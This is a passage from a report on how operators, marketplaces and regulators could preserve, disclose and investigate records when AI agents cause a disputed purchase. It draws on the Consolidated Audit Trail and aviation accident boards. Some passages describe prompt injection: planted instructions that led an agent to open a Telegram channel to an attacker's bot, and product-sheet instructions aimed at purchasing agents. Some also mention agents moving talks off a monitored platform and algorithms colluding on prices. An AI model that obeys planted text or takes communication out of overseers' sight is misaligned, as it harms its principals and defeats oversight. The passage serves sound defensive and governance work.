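A person's right to have data deleted does not apply to data that a company needs for a legal claim. The supplier may also send a country outside the EU the data needed for such a claim, even if the usual conditions for transfers are not met. Still, the supplier should not send its whole log in response to the buyer's first email, because it remains responsible for any personal data that it discloses unnecessarily.

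Trade secrets are a more serious objection in this case. The logs of the supplier's agent may reveal the lowest price it would have accepted, which the buyer could use in the next negotiation. Courts in the EU and the United States can order disclosure but restrict access, for instance to outside lawyers and experts. These powers do not guarantee access in practice. Sardianos and colleagues cite research on how defendants often cannot inspect the proprietary systems that produce evidence against them. The supplier could also use technical methods to prove a fact about its log while disclosing less of it.

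Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. A related American rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects an ordinary log, because the supplier's agent created it in the course of business, before anyone consulted a lawyer. Emailing the log to the supplier's lawyers afterward does not make it protected.

It is less clear whether a company can withhold an investigation report written after the incident. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to disclose it in 2020, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. A company that wants to protect legal advice should therefore keep it separate from the technical account of the incident.

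Using an AI model to analyse an incident may create more records that the other side can obtain. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude, which he had used on his own initiative rather than at his lawyers' direction, were not privileged. If an employee of the supplier asked a public chatbot whether the product sheet could amount to fraud, the buyer might be able to obtain that conversation.

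Fear of liability is probably the real reason for many refusals, but it is rarely a legal defence in a civil case. Wityak has seen companies document that they needed certain controls and then fail to introduce them, which affected both the regulator's response and their insurance coverage. If the supplier has an internal message warning that the sentence about limits might mislead purchasing agents, a court would consider it relevant for the same reason that it is damaging. Wityak recommends that companies record why they postponed a fix and what they did in the meantime, rather than write less down.

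The law removes some reasons to withhold information. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the buyer could not use the supplier's later correction of the product sheet to prove that the supplier was at fault, or a settlement offer to prove its claim. American companies, unlike individuals, cannot refuse to produce documents by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination. The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes about the Commission's template for general-purpose models. The buyer and the supplier could agree on the same principle for exchanging logs. The supplier would still be taking a risk, because the buyer could rely on what the logs reveal unless the agreement expressly rules that out.

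## Who holds the evidence and who investigates

A court can order the supplier in the invented purchase to hand over its records, but only after a dispute has begun, and often after months of delay. Operators can avoid much of that delay if they decide beforehand where the records will be kept, who may see which parts, and who will examine them.

### Three places to keep the records

Operators could send a copy of every record to a central database. They could keep separate logs and join the relevant parts after an incident. Or they could rely on the platform where their agents meet, such as the marketplace in the invented purchase, to log what passes between them.

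Reid and colleagues propose that each operator keep a separate log and sign its record of what its own agents did inside its own systems. A shared identity system would show whose agent each entry concerns. The signature commits the operator to one account, whether or not that account is true.

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| | Central database | Separate logs joined on demand | Platform's log |
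|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because someone stores and links every record, including the many that nobody will need | Low until an incident, then high for each one | Low, because the platform already handles the messages |
| Privacy | Weak, because one break-in could expose everyone | Strong, because contents stay with each operator | Medium, because the platform sees all messages but not the agents' other inputs |
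| Resistance to collusion | Good if both sides report each message | Good if the parties have opposing interests or outsiders hold commitments | Poor if the platform takes part |
| Speed | Fast once the records are linked | Slow if anyone refuses or uses another format | Immediate for messages, no help with anything else |

Joining logs on demand works only if somebody asks for it. If sellers' agents all drift towards high prices, every seller gains and customers may never notice. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Spotting such a pattern requires someone who can see all the prices. Reid and colleagues would therefore require members to share monitoring data with the marketplace, which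 is a step from separate logs towards a central database.

A platform's log has a different gap, because agents can communicate outside the platform. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which planted instructions that made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and answer an attacker's bot on Telegram. If the supplier's agent moved the negotiation to another service in this way, the marketplace's log would show only that the conversation had stopped.

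Combining separate logs is slow if operators build their agents with incompatible products. Reid and colleagues find that no institution is clearly responsible for the software needed to connect different vendors' identity systems. A marketplace could require its members to use one format, but nobody can require this of agents operating outside a marketplace.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States has tried the central model on a very large scale with its Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers orders for shares and options across the country's markets. One order may pass through several brokers and exchanges, which are separate companies.

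The project goes back to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, puts the losses at nearly $1 trillion. The staff of two federal regulators published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities markets. Its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains why reconstructing events across markets was so difficult before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Investigators had to translate data from several audit trails into one format and then find fields that the sources shared. Some sources had no field in common, or only one too coarse to identify a single order, and investigators might then have to match records by hand.

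An older system for requesting data from brokers, known as "blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it is little use for detecting spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them. A log that recorded agents' completed purchases but not their negotiations would have the same defect.

Brokers and exchanges now report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) whenever they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. If a broker passes an order to an exchange, both report it. The central system links the firms' order identifiers into a chain and gives the chain one number, so an investigator can follow the order without asking each firm for its records.

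The SEC called for the database in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges declared it fully operational in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives roughly $1.60 per million events, so the expense comes from the number of records collected.

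The budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million, and in March the SEC (2026) approved further cost cuts. Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* lists projected savings of $23.5 million to $32 million a year from storing less data, mainly by deleting whatever is more than three years old, and another $12.5 million to $17 million from no longer reprocessing late reports. Agent operators would face both expenses with a central database, since their logs also arrive late and investigators may need them years later.

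**Privacy.** The original plan required customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC waived that requirement in 2020, waived the one for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth in 2025, and made the changes permanent in January 2026. The database now identifies customers only by a code. An investigator who finds suspicious trades under a code has to get the name from the broker through a blue-sheet request, which the broker has ten business days to answer.

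The changes have not ended the objections. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, calls the CAT "troubled and troubling". Industry groups have also challenged its constitutionality in a class action in Texas. According to Mondaq's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*, the judge paused the case in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system, but firms had to keep reporting.

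**Funding and control.** That same month, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the database, as InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* (2025) reports. The court mainly objected that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In March 2026 the SEC adopted an interim model that splits the cost of each trade evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged that model in court eight days later.

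Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT. Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* reports criticism that this gives groups of affiliated exchanges too much influence over the budget. Of the 27 members listed in the SEC's concept release, 17 have Cboe, Nasdaq or New York Stock Exchange names.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed a rule, not yet adopted, to take direct control of the database and pay for it with money from Congress. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, had asked for this in June. Brokers and their customers would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its funding through fees, as the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out.

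The CAT had unusually good conditions for a central database, because a regulator could compel every firm to report and orders for shares consist of the same few fields. Even so, it has come to rely more on requests. Brokers keep customers' names, and since March the system no longer has to create provisional links between orders unless a regulator asks for them. Agents' records are less suited to a central database, because they contain long free text, much of it confidential, and no single authority can compel every operator to report.

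A mixed design therefore seems better for agents. A central service would hold only commitments to the operators' logs, and the operators would keep the contents. If 10,000 operators each sent a 32-byte commitment every hour, the service would receive about 7.7 megabytes a day. The platform would add its numbered record of messages.

### Disclosure in stages

Sardianos and colleagues propose that operators release the contents behind their published commitments only under legal process. An inclusion proof would then let an outsider check the supplier's entries without seeing the rest of its log or the model behind its agent. For an $18,400 order, a marketplace would need a cheaper way to require disclosure, such as a decision by an investigator whom all members have accepted in advance.

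Operators can also disclose part of an entry. If the supplier simply blacked out its lowest acceptable price, the entry's hash would no longer match the log. The recorder can avoid this by hashing each field separately when it writes the entry:

1. It adds a different random value to each field and hashes the two together.
2. It combines these hashes into one hash for the whole entry, which goes into the log.
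3. To disclose the entry later, the supplier reveals the relevant fields with their random values, and only the hashes of the other fields.
4. The investigator hashes the revealed fields, combines the results with the hashes supplied, and checks that the outcome matches the log.

Because of the random values, the buyer cannot find a hidden price by hashing every plausible amount. SD-JWT, an internet standard for digital credentials, combines random values with hashes in a similar way.

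This method lets the supplier hide a field but not change it. Field names should stay visible so the investigator knows what the supplier has withheld and can demand it. An operator that hashed each entry only as a whole can't add this option after the incident.

Some questions require access to the agent itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends access to the system as well as to records. The investigator can work on the operator's premises and take away only the results, as METR and Redwood Research largely did at OpenAI. American patent cases offer a precedent, since courts often let one side's experts read the other side's confidential source code on a computer without an internet connection.

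The supplier might show the investigator a different agent from the one that made the sale. If the published log includes a hash of the agent's settings, the investigator can detect a change to them. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the supplier can usually commit only to the model's name and version, not to the model itself. In that case, the investigator should also give the agent some of the recorded inputs and check whether it behaves as it did in the log.

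In the invented purchase, the supplier could disclose its records as follows.

| Stage | What the supplier reveals | Who sees it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour, before any incident | A commitment to its log | Anyone | Every entry |
| The buyer complains | The number of entries about this order, with proof that they are in the log | Investigator | The contents of those entries |
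| The investigator accepts the complaint | The acceptance, with its time, the order number and the price of $18,400 | Investigator and buyer | The lowest price, the agent's instructions and employees' names |
| The accounts still conflict | All versions of the product sheet, its edit history, and the agent's inputs and outputs in this negotiation | Investigator; the buyer sees only the versions its agent received | Negotiations with other customers |
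| The investigator needs a replay | Use of the agent, including its instructions and lowest price | Investigator, on the supplier's system | The agent's settings, from everyone but the investigator |

The time of acceptance might settle the dispute about the limit. The investigator would still need to see the versions of the product sheet to trace the sentence about limits, but might never need to see the lowest price. The investigator should decide when to move to the next stage, because the supplier would stop too early and the buyer would always want more.

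### Incidents provoked to obtain information

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a system just to force its operator to report the incident and reveal confidential information. Suppose a competitor of the supplier registers on the marketplace as a buyer. It lets its agent negotiate, lowers the agent's limit just before the supplier accepts, and files a complaint. If a complaint entitled it to the supplier's full log, the competitor would learn the supplier's lowest price with little more trouble than a disputed order.

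Pustozerova and colleagues respond by separating what an operator logs from what it discloses. The supplier can keep a detailed log for an investigator without putting the details in a report. Staged disclosure makes the trick much less rewarding, because the complainant never sees the confidential fields. The marketplace could also require complainants to open their own records first and watch for members who complain unusually often. A deposit would also deter fraud but might put off small buyers with honest complaints.

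Publishing only totals or averages can still expose an individual report. Suppose the marketplace publishes the average loss once it has five reports. An attacker files four false reports of $1,000 each and waits for one real report. If the published average is $6,000, the five losses add up to $30,000, so the real one was $26,000. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using broad categories with many reports in each, and mention adding noise to the published figures. Both make the reports less useful for learning.

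Too little protection is also a problem, because operators that expect every report to leak will look for reasons not to report. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting.

### Who should investigate

The operators could investigate jointly, hire an outside body, leave the matter to a regulator or rely on a permanent independent board.

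| Investigator | Power over evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators jointly | What each has agreed to share | Fast, with direct knowledge of the systems | Each has a stake in the result |
| Hired outside body | What the contract allows | Expertise and some distance | The client can set the questions and limit publication |
| Regulator | Compulsory, within its own laws | Can overcome a refusal | Operators may say little to an authority that can fine them |
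| Permanent independent board | Compulsory, if the law provides for it | Can compel evidence without punishing anyone | Expensive, so it can take few cases |

A joint investigation works well for technical faults that all the operators want to repair. It works poorly for the invented purchase, because the buyer and the supplier each gain if the other is found at fault, and the marketplace may want to protect its commission. An investigator hired by only one of them would have a similar conflict of interest. The marketplace's members could instead jointly pay an investigator whom no single member can choose or dismiss.

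A national board would not investigate one $18,400 order, but it might investigate if hundreds of purchasing agents had followed instructions in product sheets. No single buyer would see that pattern, and a supplier would have no reason to reveal it.

### What aviation offers

Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads these investigations. It can subpoena evidence but cannot fine anyone or change regulations, so it issues recommendations.

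The NTSB lets organisations with useful technical knowledge take part in its investigations as "parties". After a crash, these might include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. Their specialists join working groups and help establish the facts. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives. They can propose conclusions, but the board writes the analysis and determines the probable cause.

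American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but allows its factual reports. Courts and aviation authorities can still assign blame after their own proceedings.

The buyer and the supplier could each send an engineer to a similar investigation of the invented purchase. The investigator would publish the facts and recommend, for example, that purchasing agents recheck their limits before ordering. An arbitrator would decide separately who pays. The separation would be far from complete, because the arbitrator's decision may be easy to predict once both sides know when the supplier accepted and who wrote the sentence.

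In March 2018 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system crashed in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. Tesla held crucial data and was a party to the NTSB's investigation, but the NTSB removed it in April after it published its own statements about the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn because of restrictions on what it could say. The board still completed the investigation, whereas a voluntary investigation of an AI agent might end if the operator left.

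EU Regulation 376/2014 covers reporting, not accident investigation. It requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and other staff to report certain safety events, generally within 72 hours, and allows voluntary reports of others. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and the authorities remove personal details before storing reports in their databases. This "just culture" does not protect wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and it does not override criminal law.

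Pustozerova and colleagues see the regulation as proof that a duty to report can coexist with leniency towards the person who reports. They suggest a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. They also note a gap in that article, which would not require a provider to report that someone had taken control of its agent if no serious harm followed. Aviation staff, by contrast, also report events that could have endangered an aircraft.

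The protection would help the buyer's employee who lowered the limit without pausing the negotiation and might otherwise stay silent. It would help the supplier as a company less, because protection against an employer's sanctions does not cancel a claim for $18,400.

### Objections to the comparison

Aircraft carry flight recorders because the law requires them, and investigators know what the recorders contain. Agents have no equivalent, and without one a board could have wide powers and still find nothing to examine. This is probably the most serious objection, so minimum logging rules should come before a board or together with it. The logs would also need protection from the operator, which can often access them, whereas an airline rarely has the chance to rewrite a flight recorder after a crash.

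After a crash, airlines and manufacturers face enormous claims and have strong reasons to blame one another, though they also share an interest in public confidence in flying that the parties to an agent dispute may lack. The party system manages this conflict, imperfectly, by leaving the analysis to the board. Around 2000, the research organisation RAND warned in a study for the NTSB that the parties had conflicts of interest and that the board depended heavily on them. The same dependence would be hard to avoid with AI, because the companies that build the leading models know most about them.

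Investigations that take a year or more may also be too slow for agents, because there may be too many incidents and the models may change too quickly. A board could investigate a few representative cases, issue urgent warnings before it finishes, and require operators to preserve the model version involved. These measures would not help much if a provider had withdrawn the model before anyone noticed the harm.

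Another difficulty is that a culture of openness about honest mistakes does not fit deliberate attacks, such as a supplier planting an instruction. Aviation handles this by letting criminal investigators take over when they suspect sabotage, and the EU regulation excludes wilful misconduct from its protection. Cases are harder when nobody yet knows whether the sentence in the product sheet was a trick or careless advertising.

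Finally, a treaty that nearly every country has joined determines which country leads an air accident investigation. An incident among agents can involve several countries without anyone knowing in which one it happened. A marketplace can settle this for its members by contract, but the contract does not cover agents that meet outside any marketplace.

### Bodies for AI incidents

In a 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB, but it has not been created.

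The US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry. The board examined serious security failures, including a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, and published its findings. It had no power to subpoena evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were reviewing the "Salt Typhoon" attacks on telephone companies. A board for AI incidents would need the power to compel evidence and a basis in statute that makes its members harder to dismiss.

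Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can use these powers to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Because these investigations serve to enforce the Act and the Commission can also impose fines, the arrangement does not separate learning from blame as aviation does. It also would not cover a dispute over a single purchase.

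Reid and colleagues find that operators of agents in open environments have no forum for responding jointly to an incident and no legal cover for doing so. They mention computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks, as a model. They also consider it unclear what protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business by stopping a shared service to contain an incident.

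### What operators should agree beforehand

A marketplace can provide a forum for its own members. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree in advance on a joint response to data leaks and report incidents to one another. A similar plan for disputed transactions would have to settle who can freeze logs, who pays and who publishes.

A preservation clause can let any member freeze the logs about its own transaction. The freeze could lapse after 30 days unless the investigator extends it, so nobody can use it to fill a competitor's storage. Stopping another company's agent does much more damage, so only the investigator or the marketplace should be able to order a stop, for a short period and on stated grounds. The agreement should also specify who compensates that company if the order was a mistake.

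The dispute over the CAT shows why the members should agree on how to share the cost before they build anything. They could pay for investigations from a common fund. A marketplace with 500 members that expects 20 investigations a year at $3,000 each would need $60,000 a year, or $120 per member. If the buyer had to pay the $3,000 alone, it would risk about a sixth of the disputed amount before knowing whether it was right. The members should also cap the annual budget and give each corporate group one vote, however many accounts it has.

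The investigator should give each party a fixed time to correct errors and identify trade secrets, then publish the findings. A party should be able to add a dissenting statement but not veto the report. Before publication, the parties should not release evidence selectively, as Tesla did. The investigator should issue urgent warnings without waiting for this process. If the supplier's product sheet is still online, the investigator should tell other buyers at once that it contains an instruction for purchasing agents, without saying who put it there or whether it caused the disputed order.
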